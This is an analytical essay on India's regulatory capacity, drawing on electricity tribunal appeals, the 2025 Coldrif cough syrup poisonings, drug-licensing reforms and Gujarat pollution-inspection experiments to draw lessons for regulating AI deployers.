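# AI oversight in states with limited regulatory capacity: lessons from Indian drug and technology regulation

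## Regulatory capacity and how India regulates

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to find out whether firms and people follow its rules, and to act when they do not. Countries with nearly identical statutes can have very different regulatory capacity. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. India, Brazil and Indonesia are importing states, meaning their people and firms mostly use frontier models developed by foreign companies. Their governments have to deal with both a distant developer and a local deployer, an organisation that uses a model in a product, service or decision. Examples of deployers include a bank that screens loan applicants with a model and a hospital that uses one to summarise patient records.

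India has regulated medicines and internet services for decades, and has enforced its rules unevenly in both. That record is the best available guide to how AI rules would fare there.

### The four parts of regulatory capacity

A regulator has to write rules that its staff can apply, detect breaches, impose penalties, and defend its decisions in court. It can do one of these tasks well and another badly.

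A detailed rule is not necessarily workable. India's state electricity commissions have elaborate regulations for calculating tariffs. Yet *Examining the performance of ERCs at APTEL* (Jain, Patel and Sane, 2025) studied ten states and found that tariffs were the most litigated subject in nine of them.

To detect violations, a regulator first needs staff. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) report in *What happens when the CCI decides not to investigate?* that 42% of sanctioned posts at the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, are vacant.

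A regulator may also know about a breach and be unable to stop it. *Is India a Flailing State?* (Pritchett 2009) describes a trial at rural clinics in Rajasthan, where about half the medical staff were absent on any given day. Newly added nurses had to stamp a time clock, a local charity made spot checks, and a nurse who missed more than half her assigned days without a good excuse could lose pay. Attendance rose at first, but within months it had fallen to about a third on the monitored days, the same as at clinics outside the scheme.

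Court review is the easiest of the four to measure, because tribunals publish their orders. Jain and colleagues collected 919 appeals against electricity regulators that the national appellate tribunal decided between 2013 and 2022. The tribunal dismissed 314 of them, leaving the regulator's decision in place. It allowed 352 in full and 145 in part, and the other 108 ended in some other way. In 200 of the successful appeals, it sent the matter back for a fresh decision, which it typically does when a regulator has skipped a procedural step or failed to establish the facts. Results varied considerably by state, with Rajasthan's commission winning 45 of 87 appeals and Karnataka's losing 103 of 171 outright. Firms presumably appeal the orders they expect to overturn, so these figures are a poor guide to the average order, but they do show how often a regulator can decide a case and then lose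 it on appeal. In Maharashtra, about a third of the disputed issues concerned procedure or jurisdiction, which a regulator can largely fix by following existing law.

### The flailing state and premature imitation

Pritchett calls India a "flailing state" because its central institutions are capable but no longer control the daily conduct of field officials such as police officers, teachers, engineers and health workers. He had worked in India for the World Bank and thought senior Indian officials were more capable than the Bank's own staff.

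His clearest example is the driving licence. Researchers in Delhi split people who were about to apply for one into three groups. One group got a bonus for obtaining a licence quickly, another got free driving lessons, and a comparison group got nothing. Many applicants hired an agent to handle the process. In the comparison group, only 12% of those who used an agent took the official driving test, against 94% of those who did not. An independent driving school then tested the new licence holders, and 69% of the agents' clients in the comparison group failed on questions so basic that the instructors would not get into a car with them. The free lessons did not change people's chances of getting a licence.

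Applicants rarely bribed officials directly. They paid an agent, and Pritchett infers that the agent shared the money with officials. This is more troubling than ordinary petty corruption because the one step officials let paying applicants skip was the driving test, which Delhi formally required and which gave the licence its purpose.

The economists Rajagopalan and Tabarrok argue that India copies rich countries' laws before it has the staff and institutions to enforce them, which they call premature imitation. In their view, Indian elites take their idea of normal policy from their Western counterparts. Tabarrok compares Indian and American spending in a blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Premature Imitation and India's Flailing State*. India's central government spends roughly $235 per person and has nearly all the inspections and regulations that the United States has. American federal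 spending per person was five times higher in 1902 than India's was in 2006, and the American government of 1902 attempted much less. Having too many rules also does harm, because officials who can't enforce them all may take bribes over which ones to enforce.

The pair's main example is a 2017 law that raised paid maternity leave from 12 weeks to 26. Most Indian women do not work for pay, and most of those who do are in informal jobs or work for employers too small for the law to cover. Scroll.in quotes a rough estimate from their paper that the law could reach 1.3% of the labour force. They call the law "phantom legislation", a phrase they borrow from the legal scholar Antony Allott.

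Later evidence complicates that example. *The Effects of Mandated Maternity Leave on Labor Market Outcomes in India* (Ghosh, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that had offered only 12 weeks before the law with firms that already gave 26. Nearly all the women surveyed took the full leave once the law took effect. But women's employment at the affected firms fell by 6% within six months and 10% within four years, and the whole decline was among women aged 18 to 35. The law clearly had strong effects, some of them bad, on the registered firms it reached, and almost none on the rest of the economy. An AI law could easily produce the same pattern, because large registered deployers are the easiest to find.

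Rajagopalan and Tabarrok conclude that a state with little capacity should presume in favour of markets, even imperfect ones, and save its officials for the tasks that matter most. A summary of Rajagopalan's talk at Manthan, a public discussion forum, puts this in Pritchett's terms: if the state is flailing, perhaps the head should issue fewer commands. Other Indian scholars put more weight on how the state builds its regulators. Jaitly and Shah (2026), in *Regulation in India*, accept that the state has taken on too much, but they trace poor performance to statutes that give regulators vague goals, sweeping powers and few checks. They think better statutes would create capacity over time. The two sides disagree about whether capacity is fixed and must be rationed, or whether good institutional design can produce more of it within a few years. Their remedies are compatible, since a new AI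 regulator could begin with both few duties and a tightly drafted statute.

India does some very hard things well, which counts against the pessimistic account above. *Weak Public Institutions Behind India's Low State Capacity* (Vaishnav, Mehta and Kapur, 2017) cites elections for 850 million eligible voters, a census of 1.2 billion people and an effective space programme. More recently, the government has used digital payments to send welfare benefits straight to recipients, verifying their identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. In *Has India's 'flailing state' been turned upside down?* (2022), Vaishnav suggested that Pritchett's picture may have inverted, with local delivery improving while elite bodies such as the Election Commission lost credibility. He adds that some poor households have lost benefits because of these technical fixes.

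In *Why Does the Indian State Both Fail and Succeed?*, Kapur (2020) argues that the Indian state does better when a task is episodic and has a built-in end, such as an election, and worse when it has to deliver every day through local officials. Factory inspection never ends, and a factory owner may gain from defeating it, whereas a household waiting for a bank transfer has no reason to obstruct the payment. India's successes therefore count against any general claim that it cannot administer things, but they give only limited reassurance about routine enforcement. This pattern suggests that India would cope better with an AI rule that a small central team could check against a few large companies than with one that needed inspectors in every district.

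### Who makes and enforces the rules

India has a union (central) government and 28 state governments. The Constitution divides lawmaking power between them through three lists, as *Enumeration of Legislative Powers in India* (2023) explains. Parliament alone legislates on the union list, state legislatures legislate on the state list, and both may legislate on the concurrent list. The Constitution of India's *Seventh Schedule* makes telephones, wireless, broadcasting and "other like forms of communication" union subjects, and police, public health and hospitals state subjects. The Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment's *Seventh Schedule* lists "Drugs and poisons" as entry 19 of the concurrent list.

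The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Constitutional Provisions* lists drug standards among the subjects on which the union government only makes law, except in the union territories, which it also administers. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), the national drug regulator, approves new medicines, but each state's licensing authority licenses and inspects the factories. This split is a recurring issue in the cough syrup deaths of recent years. It also means that state governments of very different quality carry out the same drug law. In the Mercatus Center's *Arvind Subramanian and Devesh Kapur on India's Precocious Development Odyssey*, Rajagopalan observes that Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Kerala have matched China's performance while Bihar has stagnated, all under the same constitution.

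None of the lists mentions AI. Parliament could probably regulate it under the communications entry or under entry 97 of the union list, which covers any matter the other two lists leave out. Many likely deployers of AI, such as police forces and public hospitals, would still belong to the states.

Acts of Parliament tend to set out principles and leave the details to delegated legislation, the binding rules that a ministry makes under powers an act gives it. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia each have a general statute on how officials make such rules. India has none, according to PRS Legislative Research's *How long can the central government take to frame rules*, and whether a ministry must consult the public depends on the act. A 2014 government policy offers guidance on consultation. Parliament's checks are modest. A ministry must lay its rules before both houses only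 if the parent act requires it, as The Wire's *Delegated Legislation* explains, though bills have regularly included such a clause since 1971. In the lower house, the Lok Sabha's *Subordinate Legislation Committee*, which dates from 1953, examines whether ministries stay within their powers. A ministry can therefore change an industry's obligations quickly and with little debate, which is both useful and risky when the technology is changing fast.

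For most of India's history since independence, ministries regulated industries themselves. According to *Building State capacity for regulation in India* (Roy, Shah and colleagues, 2018), ministries had limited means of policing compliance, ministers brought politics into individual licensing decisions, and the government often owned companies in the industry it regulated. After the market reforms of 1991, Parliament handed many sectors to specialised regulators. *Building State Capacity in Regulation Through Performance Evaluation of Regulators* (Krishnan, 2024) dates this change to 1992 for capital markets, 1997 for telecommunications, 1999 for insurance, 2002 for competition and 2003 for electricity.

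These bodies are independent to varying degrees. In many of them, the same organisation writes the regulations, investigates firms and judges them, functions that other countries keep apart. Roy and colleagues found that regulators had mostly carried over the ministries' weak procedures and recruited from the same civil service. They are also small. Jaitly and Shah put the telecom regulator's staff at about 300. Drug and internet regulation largely missed this wave of reform. CDSCO sits within the health ministry, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes internet rules itself and leads on AI policy. This older model, in which regulators are close to ministers, matters most for AI.

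A person or firm can challenge government action in a state's high court under Article 226 of the Constitution or, where fundamental rights are at stake, go directly to the Supreme Court under Article 32. Where Parliament has created an expert tribunal, the tribunal hears appeals against a regulator's orders, but only the high courts and the Supreme Court can decide whether the regulator's rules are valid. The Supreme Court made this division for electricity in 2010, as DAKSH's *Appellate review of expert regulators* recounts. Litigants sometimes take disputes that belong in a tribunal to a high court. *Bypassing expert tribunals through writs*, by Aggarwal and Patel, discusses a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a high court should have sent a technical electricity dispute to the tribunal instead of deciding it.

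India also allows public interest litigation. Around 1980, judges relaxed the rule that only an injured party may sue, so that others could sue on the public's behalf. A campaigner or a doctor can therefore take a ministry or regulator to court for failing to act, as well as for the orders it issues. Vaishnav dates the Supreme Court's more assertive role to the late 1980s, when governments were weakening, and thinks the court has lately become reluctant to intervene in the largest constitutional disputes. Court review is also slow. Vaishnav and colleagues counted a backlog of more than 31 million cases in 2017, up to a tenth of which were at least ten years old.

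### What drugs and the internet can teach about AI

Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to specific market failures. Jaitly and Shah name asymmetric information, harm to third parties, and market power. Medicines, internet platforms and AI models share enough of these problems to be worth comparing.

In all three fields, firms know far more than the officials who regulate them. A drug company holds its own trial data and production records, a platform knows how it ranks posts, and a model's developer knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in testing. The harm also tends to be spread thinly over many users. A patient who does not recover may never suspect the tablets, and a loan applicant rejected by a faulty model may not know that a model was involved. Few such people will sue, so enforcement is left to the state.

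Foreign suppliers also matter in all three, though to different degrees. India approves medicines that foreign companies have developed and tested abroad, but it also has a very large drug industry, whose factories Indian inspectors can enter. The big internet platforms are mostly American, so the internet cases are the better guide to dealing with a company whose engineers and servers are abroad. They are a weaker guide in another respect, because Indian internet law developed around services that carry other people's words, while an AI model produces the words itself.

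The comparison with drugs is weakest on testing. A laboratory can measure a contaminant in one bottle of syrup and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. If the factory mixed the batch evenly, the result holds for every other bottle in it, and a second laboratory can check it. There is no comparable measurement for a general-purpose model, because its output depends on what the user types, the deployer's instructions and the other software the deployer has connected to it. The same model may draft a lease and answer a question about chest pain. Any set of test questions samples a small part of that range of uses, and a developer that hosts the model on its own servers can change it the day after the test.

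Some duties concerning AI models are simple to check. An official can establish whether a hospital told patients that software wrote their advice, whether a deployer reported an accident on time, or how often a loan-screening system makes errors on a fixed set of past applications. Experience with drug inspection carries over fairly well to duties like these, but it helps much less with a rule that requires an official to certify an entire model as safe.

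## Inspection and penalties: the cough syrup poisonings

Indian companies that make liquid medicines must test their ingredients for diethylene glycol (DEG), a poisonous industrial solvent. The legal limit is 0.1%, and compliance is easy to check. But manufacturers have broken this rule for decades, and hundreds of people have died in India and abroad. The Coldrif poisonings of 2025 are an unusually well-documented example.

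### What a breach costs a manufacturer

A manufacturer that is tempted to skip a test can compare what it would save with what it should expect to lose. The expected loss is the product of four factors:

Expected cost of a breach = chance of an inspection × chance that the inspector finds the breach × chance that a penalty sticks × size of the penalty

In this invented example, a factory that skips tests has a 61% chance of being inspected this year, an inspector who comes has a 50% chance of noticing the missing tests, and one discovery in ten leads to a ₹1,000,000 penalty that lasts. The expected cost of skipping the tests is 0.61 × 0.5 × 0.1 × ₹1,000,000 = ₹30,500. If skipping them saves more than that, a firm that cares only about money will do so.

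| Factor | Value in the example | Highest possible value | Expected cost if only this factor rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 0.61 | 1 | ₹50,000 |
| Chance that the inspector finds the breach | 0.5 | 1 | ₹61,000 |
| Chance that a penalty sticks | 0.1 | 1 | ₹305,000 |
| Size of the penalty | ₹1,000,000 | No fixed limit | ₹61,000 if the penalty doubles |

Raising the penalty probably costs the least, because Parliament only has to change a number. But a small firm cannot pay more than it owns, and officials may hesitate to ruin a company over a missed test, which would lower the third factor. More inspections would require paying more salaries every year, and in this example they could raise the expected cost by at most about two thirds.

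The chance that a penalty is enforced could rise far more than the other factors. Publishing each suspension and checking that closed factories stay closed are cheap ways to raise it. Criminal convictions are slower and more expensive. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.4 would increase the expected cost to ₹122,000 without any extra inspections.

The formula is a simplification. It ignores delay, and managers act on their own estimate of the odds, which may be far off. The formula describes the decision to skip tests, since hardly any manufacturer intends to poison its customers.

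### The Coldrif deaths

Diethylene glycol (DEG) is colourless and sweet like glycerin, which thickens many syrups, but it costs far less. *DEG deaths* (Nagarajan, 2025) lists Indian poisonings that killed 15 children in Chennai in 1972, at least 14 people in Mumbai in 1986, 11 in Bihar in 1988, 33 in Gurgaon in 1998, and 13 in Jammu and Kashmir and Himachal Pradesh in 2020. ThePrint's *A cough syrup’s trail of death, Kanchipuram to Chhindwara* counts another 141 children in Gambia, Uzbekistan and Cameroon whose deaths investigators have linked to Indian syrups. The United States has recorded no DEG deaths since 1937, when a poisoning killed 107 people and prompted a new drug law.

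Sresan Pharmaceuticals made Coldrif, a cold syrup for children, at a factory with about 15 workers in Kanchipuram, Tamil Nadu. The company got its licence in 2011, according to Outlook India's *CDSCO Investigation Exposes Regulatory Lapses In Coldrif Cough Syrup Case*, although South First's *‘Leaking equipment and non-pharma materials’* (2025) dates the start of operations to 1990. In 2019 the state's drug controller found that another Sresan syrup did not match its label.

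Sresan made the poisonous batch, SR-13, in May 2025. ThePrint reconstructed what followed. In late August, sick children began arriving at a private clinic in Parasia, a rural block of Chhindwara district in Madhya Pradesh. Doctors in Nagpur, where the worst cases went, noticed that many children with kidney failure came from the same block and alerted Chhindwara's district hospital on 16 September. Health teams tested the water, checked food and looked for infections carried by rodents. Only one child per household had fallen ill, which made water an unlikely cause, and nearly every home had a bottle of Coldrif.

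A central team arrived on 24 September. The district banned the sale of the syrup on 27 September and sent samples to a laboratory in Bhopal two days later. Madhya Pradesh's drug controller did not write to Tamil Nadu until 1 October.

Tamil Nadu then moved quickly. Its drugs department told South First that it received the message at 3.37 pm on a public holiday and began investigating at 4 pm. By 3 October its laboratory had found 48.6% DEG in the batch, nearly 500 times the limit, and the department had ordered Sresan to stop production. The long delay came earlier, in the month before anyone asked Tamil Nadu to inspect the factory. Nagarajan notes that the union health ministry at first ruled out adulteration and changed its position only after Tamil Nadu published the laboratory result.

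The recall was mostly improvised. Indian regulators leave recalls to manufacturers and do not check whether the recalls work. Officials in Chhindwara photographed the bottle and shared the picture on WhatsApp so that village health workers who did not read English could recognise it. They recovered 430 bottles from shops, but about 200 of the 600 bottles that a distributor had sent to the district remained untraced. The same weakness had already led to a death in 2020, when a child in Himachal Pradesh died from syrup with the same batch number as syrup that had killed 12 children in Jammu and Kashmir months earlier.

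Published death tolls range from 20 to 30, partly because they cover different places and dates. In October 2025, ThePrint counted 21 deaths in Madhya Pradesh and three in Rajasthan, while NDTV's *Amid Cough Syrup Deaths, Big Reveal In Centre's 2024 Audit* (2025) reported 23 in Madhya Pradesh alone. A year later, Business Standard's *CDSCO mandates digital batch-wise clearance for high-risk pharma solvents* (2026) reported "at least 22", counting only Chhindwara. Reports of the court cases have the highest numbers. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) gives 26 for Madhya Pradesh, and Pahwa (2026), in *MP High Court Denies Bail To Medicine Manufacturer In Coldrif Cough Syrup*, refers to 30 alleged deaths. The later figures are probably more accurate, though Nagarajan warns that the full toll may never be known because nobody seems to have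 recorded where all the bottles went.

### What inspectors found, and when

When Tamil Nadu's inspectors examined Sresan, they recorded 364 violations, 39 critical and 325 major. The company had no working quality assurance department, kept falsified records, used untested water and had nothing to keep out insects or rats. The propylene glycol it used as a solvent in its syrups was not pharmaceutical grade, and the company did not test it for toxic contaminants. An inspector could have noticed much of this without laboratory tests.

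Some of the violations may not yet have been enforceable. Inspectors measured the factory against a revised manufacturing standard that the government issued in December 2023, but small and medium manufacturers had an extension until December 2025 to comply. The duty to test ingredients long predated the revised standard.

Accounts still conflict over whether anyone had inspected the factory before. Tamil Nadu's health secretary told NDTV that the department inspected Sresan in 2021 and 2022 and imposed penalties both times (*Tamil Nadu Government Shifts Blame To AIADMK Over Drug Test Shortfalls*, 2025). He admitted lapses over the following two years, for which the state suspended two senior inspectors. But a report by the Tamil Nadu Health Development Association, a local health group, found that the factory had gone at least 14 years without the required annual inspection (South First,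 *TNHDA flags regulatory gaps in drug monitoring after toxic cough syrup tragedy*, 2026).

The two accounts imply failures in different factors of the formula. If the association is right, the chance of an inspection was close to zero. If the health secretary is right, inspectors came and penalised the company, but the penalties were too small or too brief to change how it worked. The second failure would be more worrying, because more inspections would not have fixed it.

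### The state audit

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, had examined Tamil Nadu's drug inspections before the deaths. An appendix to its *Report No. 5 of 2024* (2024) gives yearly figures from 2016–17 to 2020–21. Over those five years, inspectors carried out 311,141 of 504,180 planned inspections (62%) and collected 45,072 of 92,352 required samples (49%). Free Press Journal's *CAG report reveals Tamil Nadu drug testing lapses* rounds the first figure down to "around 61%".

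These numbers, which many people took as the explanation for the Coldrif deaths, are weaker evidence than they look. The CAG's chapter *Adequacy and Effectiveness of Regulatory Mechanisms* (2024) shows that inspectors' duties cover shops, wholesalers and hospitals as well as factories. Tamil Nadu has about 400 drug factories, and the target was roughly 100,000 inspections a year, so visiting every factory once a year would take up less than half of one percent of the target. Even with a 40% shortfall, the department could have visited every factory in the state several times, and meeting the target in full would not have required a visit to Sresan.

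The audit period also ended four years before the poisonings, and the state told the auditor in August 2022 that it had since hired 45 inspectors and was meeting its targets. The sampling shortfall is perhaps more significant, because samples let a regulator catch a bad medicine without knowing anything about the factory. Inspectors in Tamil Nadu were collecting fewer than half the samples the department had asked for.

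### Was it a shortage of staff?

CAG attributed both shortfalls to vacant inspector posts. Nagarajan, a journalist, doubts that staff numbers explain the failure to inspect factories. Tamil Nadu has 14 senior drug inspectors and 148 drug inspectors. If each senior inspector visited three factories a month, they would make 14 × 3 × 12 = 504 visits a year, more than enough for about 400 factories.

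Published staff counts differ, but most can be reconciled. In April 2025 The Health Master, a pharmacy news site, reported that the state had 146 sanctioned posts for drug inspectors, with 120 filled and 26 recruits due by June. If all the recruits arrived, the total was close to Nagarajan's 148. The health secretary's figure of 90 new inspectors counts recent hires, so it does not conflict with either. However, South First reported in October 2025 that many inspector posts and several senior positions were still empty. That is hard to reconcile with all inspector posts being filled in June, though the report may describe an earlier situation.

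Nagarajan's calculation is fairly consistent with the only inspection whose length is public, Sresan's, which took a team led by one senior inspector two days. At that pace, inspecting 400 factories would take each of the 14 senior inspectors about 57 days a year. Three visits a month each leaves little slack, since three vacancies among the 14 would cut the yearly total to 396 visits, just short of the 400 factories. But the department could still have managed by sending ordinary inspectors to some factories or by checking slightly fewer shops. Madhya Pradesh had 79 inspectors for almost 270 factories, or fewer than four factories per inspector.

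A staff shortage therefore explains the missed target for all premises much better than it explains the missed factories. The department had enough staff to visit every factory once a year, but it either sent them elsewhere or did not act on what they found. Randomised trials of pollution inspections in Gujarat offer better evidence than any single disaster on whether more visits would have made factories safer.

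Nagarajan's explanation is that the system is deliberately opaque and its penalties are easy to undo. One of her examples is Marion Biotech. Das's *WHO issues a 'medical product alert' for Marion Biotech cough syrup* links the company's syrup to the deaths of 18 children in Uzbekistan. The authorities "permanently" cancelled its licence in March 2023, but by August it had permission to resume making every product that did not contain propylene glycol. The criminal case was still unresolved in late 2025.

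The second company, Riemann Labs in Madhya Pradesh, made the syrup behind the deaths in Cameroon. The syrup contained 26% DEG. The state sealed the premises and suspended the licence in August 2023. Within a year the owner had reopened nearby under the same licence number. The regulator took no action until it filed a case on 8 October 2025, when Coldrif was being widely covered in the press.

Two notorious cases are too few to show how often suspended licences are restored. But these cases drew the most publicity and foreign pressure, so regulators are probably no firmer with lesser-known companies. Her claim about opacity is easier to confirm, because nobody outside the department can look up when an inspector last visited Sresan. That is why the state and the health association can give such different accounts of the same factory.

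Penalties after a disaster are severe. South First reports that the charge against Sresan carries at least ten years in prison and a fine of at least ₹10 lakh (₹1,000,000). Madhya Pradesh police arrested the owner in October 2025. *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that the state's high court granted bail in July 2026 to the solvent supplier and a sales representative. The Supreme Court refused bail in November to the doctor who had prescribed the syrup. In December, more than a year after the deaths, the courts were still dealing with bail, and the high court refused the owner's application, which he had made on medical grounds.

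Manufacturers can see from this record that skipping the tests has almost no consequences in an ordinary year, though it may ruin them in the rare year when children die and somebody traces the cause. Most managers who take the risk will never face that outcome, so a longer prison sentence would do little to deter them.

### CDSCO recommends and the states decide

CDSCO, the national regulator, has had its own failures in approving new medicines, but it has limited power over existing factories. A junior health minister described the procedure in a reply to Parliament in August 2026 (Bajeli-Datt, 2026, *'Erring pharma companies'*). CDSCO's zonal offices send their inspection reports and recommendations to the state licensing authority. Only the state authority can then issue a show-cause notice (a formal demand that the company explain why it should not be penalised), stop production, suspend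 or cancel the licence, or prosecute.

The central and state regulators worked badly together over Coldrif. According to a PTI report in Outlook India, CDSCO officials said Tamil Nadu inspected Sresan on 1 and 2 October without informing them, took no part in CDSCO's own inspection on 3 October despite several requests, and was slow to share the laboratory result. CDSCO advised the state on 4 October to cancel the licence, and its officials complained days later that nothing had happened. Tamil Nadu had already stopped production on 3 October. It had also served a show-cause notice giving Sresan until 12 October to reply, and planned to cancel the licence on 13 October. The dispute was largely about whether the company should get that time before cancellation.

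State officials said central inspectors should have visited the factory every three years but never did. CDSCO replied that it did not know the factory existed. Manufacturers must enter their products on a national portal called Sugam, and in 2023 CDSCO began building a central database and sent the states reminders about it. Sresan never registered, and Tamil Nadu never made it do so. CDSCO's explanation is not entirely convincing, because the union government had listed Sresan among Tamil Nadu's drug producers in a 2020 reply to Parliament.

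A regulator cannot inspect a factory that is not on its list, however many inspectors it has. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it had no register of the hospitals and banks that use a model.

CDSCO was also short of staff. According to The Health Master, a November 2024 list showed that 230 of its 419 inspector posts were vacant, and 49 of those have since been filled. Even fully staffed, CDSCO could only have made recommendations.

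The division of powers also weakens a state's incentive to regulate strictly, because the state that licenses a factory gets the jobs and taxes, while the patients may live and vote in another state. Madhya Pradesh's chief minister blamed Tamil Nadu for the deaths, yet his own state had let Riemann reopen after its syrup killed children in Cameroon. Giving CDSCO the final say might help, but the union government has also protected foreign customers before Indian ones. In June 2023 it required that government-approved laboratories test cough syrup for export, but not syrup for sale in India.

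### What the government has changed

The government has announced a series of measures, some of which began before Coldrif. They act on different factors of the formula.

The largest is a programme of risk-based inspections, in which CDSCO and the states choose factories that seem more likely to have problems. Bajeli-Datt reports more than 1,040 premises inspected since December 2022 and more than 950 resulting actions by state authorities. The ratio of actions to inspections suggests that inspectors find breaches easily, even allowing for factories that received more than one action. But the actions include warning letters and show-cause notices as well as cancelled licences, and the minister gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many penalties lasted. The programme had also been running for nearly two and a half years when Sresan made its fatal batch.

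Better lists of factories would help regulators choose which ones to inspect. CDSCO's *Minutes of 69th DCC held on 24.06.2026* (2026) record a recommendation that all licence applications go through the national online licensing system. That would make small factories like Sresan visible to CDSCO and so more likely to be inspected. In the same month, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *G.S.R. 477(E)* (2026) removed the word "syrup" from an entry in Schedule K, the list of medicines exempt from certain licensing rules. The change should bring more sellers under inspection, which gives the same inspectors more shops to visit.

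A CDSCO order of 27 October 2026 bars suppliers of ten high-risk ingredients, including glycerine and propylene glycol, from distributing any pharmaceutical-grade batch until they have entered its details in a government system and received an electronic clearance. Business Standard reports that drug companies support the idea but expect delays at first. The order raises the chance of finding a breach because it replaces occasional visits with a record of every batch, and the system issues the clearance itself.

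It might not have stopped Coldrif, however. Sresan used solvent that was not pharmaceutical grade, and NDTV reported that inspectors found containers of DEG at the factory but no bills for them. A company that buys industrial solvent off the books never enters the system. To catch it, an inspector would have to compare the syrup a factory has made with the solvent it has clearance for, which is a fairly simple check. In October 2025, CDSCO had also told solvent makers to upload their batch details, and its stricter order a year later suggests that many had not.

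Public naming would mainly make penalties harder to evade. *Drug Companies May Be Named Publicly* (Sharma, 2026) describes a CDSCO expert committee's recommendation that state regulators publish their enforcement actions online and report them to CDSCO every month. Some manufacturers had been bidding for government contracts with photocopies of cancelled licences. A hospital could catch this by checking a public list, and a company in Riemann's position would find it harder to reopen quietly. Naming also increases the penalty, since buyers may go elsewhere. It costs very little and is the best value of all these measures. As of July 2026, the committee's proposal was still only a recommendation.

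The most contested measure is a draft rule that the health ministry announced on 4 November 2026. If a government laboratory found a medicine "not of standard quality" on a critical measure, such as strength, impurities or sterility, the finding would trigger an immediate suspension, and officials would no longer have to wait for a show-cause notice. According to webindia123's agency report *Instant freeze on substandard drugs*, the suspension would end only after the company had found and fixed the cause and an official had checked the fix on site. The laboratory would send its report to CDSCO, the state authority, the manufacturer and the marketer at the same time.

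The suspension would apply only to the licence for the drug that failed, as Makhana Mornings' *India’s drug-quality proposal focuses on the gap between testing and action* (2026) explains. Some coverage, including Hindustan Times' *Makers of NSQ drugs may immediately lose their licences* (2026), gave the impression that a company would lose its whole business over one bad result. The idea predates Coldrif, as Sharma (2025) reported the plan in May 2025 in *Drug firms failing quality check may lose licence*. Sharma noted that the existing rules did not specify what should happen to a company after a failed batch. The company could withdraw that batch and keep making the medicine.

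The draft rule would make a penalty more likely to stand, and the on-site check would make it harder to reverse. The rule would have made little difference to Coldrif, because Tamil Nadu stopped production on the day of the laboratory result. It would mainly help in the far more common case of a weak or impure medicine that gets no press coverage. Even then, it can only work on medicines that somebody has sampled, and Tamil Nadu's inspectors were collecting only half their target number of samples when the auditor last checked.

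The rule's effect depends on its final wording. The agency report describes a rule that allows licensing authorities to suspend, while Makhana Mornings describes a suspension that follows from the test result. If suspension is optional, a manufacturer can still lobby the state authority, and the third factor will stay low in the states where it is low now. Automatic suspension would prevent such lobbying, but it would also halt some good medicines when a laboratory makes a mistake. Manufacturers had already objected in mid-2025, Singh reported in *Drugmakers may lose product licence if govt labs flag quality failures*. On 1 December 2026, Kumar (2026) reported in the Hindi newspaper *Nai Dunia* that Laghu Udyog Bharati, an association of small businesses, had written to the prime minister to oppose the draft as harmful to small and medium-sized firms.

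## Field experiments on inspection, auditors and pollution markets in Gujarat

We cannot tell from the Coldrif case whether extra inspections would have made Sresan's factory safer, because nobody knows what the company would have done under closer watch. Comparing heavily inspected factories with rarely inspected ones doesn't help much, because inspectors mostly go where they expect trouble, so the most inspected factories often have the worst records. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which factories get extra visits and comparing them with the rest.

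Economists have run such trials on Indian companies in pollution control, where enforcement works much as it does for drugs. National law sets minimum standards, and a board in each state enforces them. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) is responsible for about 20,000 plants in one of India's most industrial states. The working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) found that GPCB was inspecting its most polluting category of plant about half as often as the rules required, and that many state boards had left a quarter or more of their posts unfilled. In three studies between 2009 and 2021, GPCB let economists change how it treated randomly chosen plants.

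### Doubling the inspections

From mid-2009 to mid-2011, GPCB more than doubled inspections at half of a sample of 960 highly polluting small and medium-sized plants. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that each chosen plant got one guaranteed visit at the start of the year and a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters. Local officers still decided which of the other plants to visit. The trial therefore both added inspections and removed the officers' choice of where the added ones went.

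The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from. At the end of the experiment, a survey team independent of the regulator's inspectors measured pollution at 791 of the plants. Most of the plants it did not measure had closed, in similar proportions in both groups.

The board's records show that with the extra visits, inspectors found many more plants over the legal limit and cited plants for violations more than twice as often. But compliance rose by only four percentage points, and if the visits had no effect, chance would still produce a change at least that large about 9% of the time. Average pollution did not fall measurably, because the improvement came mostly from plants just over the limit, which needed only small cuts to comply.

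The board's penalties explain much of this. GPCB can shut a plant by cutting off its water and electricity, and it does so fairly often, typically for about three and a half weeks. It mostly reserves closure for plants that exceed the limit at least fivefold. The random visits found no more of these extreme polluters than usual, so they led to more letters but no more closures. In terms of the deterrence formula, the trial raised the chance of an inspection but not the chance of a serious penalty.

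The board often took no action even against extreme polluters. In the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) analysed thousands of points at which the board could have acted against a plant. It took no action about 83% of the time, and about 70% of the time when the plant's last reading was more than five times the limit. When the board did pursue a plant, the case could take months. In one example, inspectors visited in September 2008 and the board ordered closure in January. The plant installed new equipment, inspectors visited twice more, and the board ordered closure again in May. It lifted the order in late June, after the plant had changed its production process.

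The economists also tested a much cheaper measure, a letter reminding plants of their duty to meet the limits. GPCB sent it to randomly chosen plants shortly before the final survey. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance, though the plants had only weeks to react.

### Why discretion helped

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide case by case whether and how a rule applies. In the published version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that replacing discretion over inspections with a lottery would have made enforcement worse, even though discretion is distrusted in India for good reasons.

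The economists built a mathematical model of the board's behaviour to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing them at random. In the model, the regulator has a limited number of inspections and an imperfect signal of how dirty each plant is, and it sends inspectors where it expects them to cut the most pollution. The experiment helped the economists estimate some of the model's parameters because, unlike the usual visits, the random ones did not depend on the signal. They could then simulate the same number of inspections with plants chosen at random and with plants chosen by the regulator.

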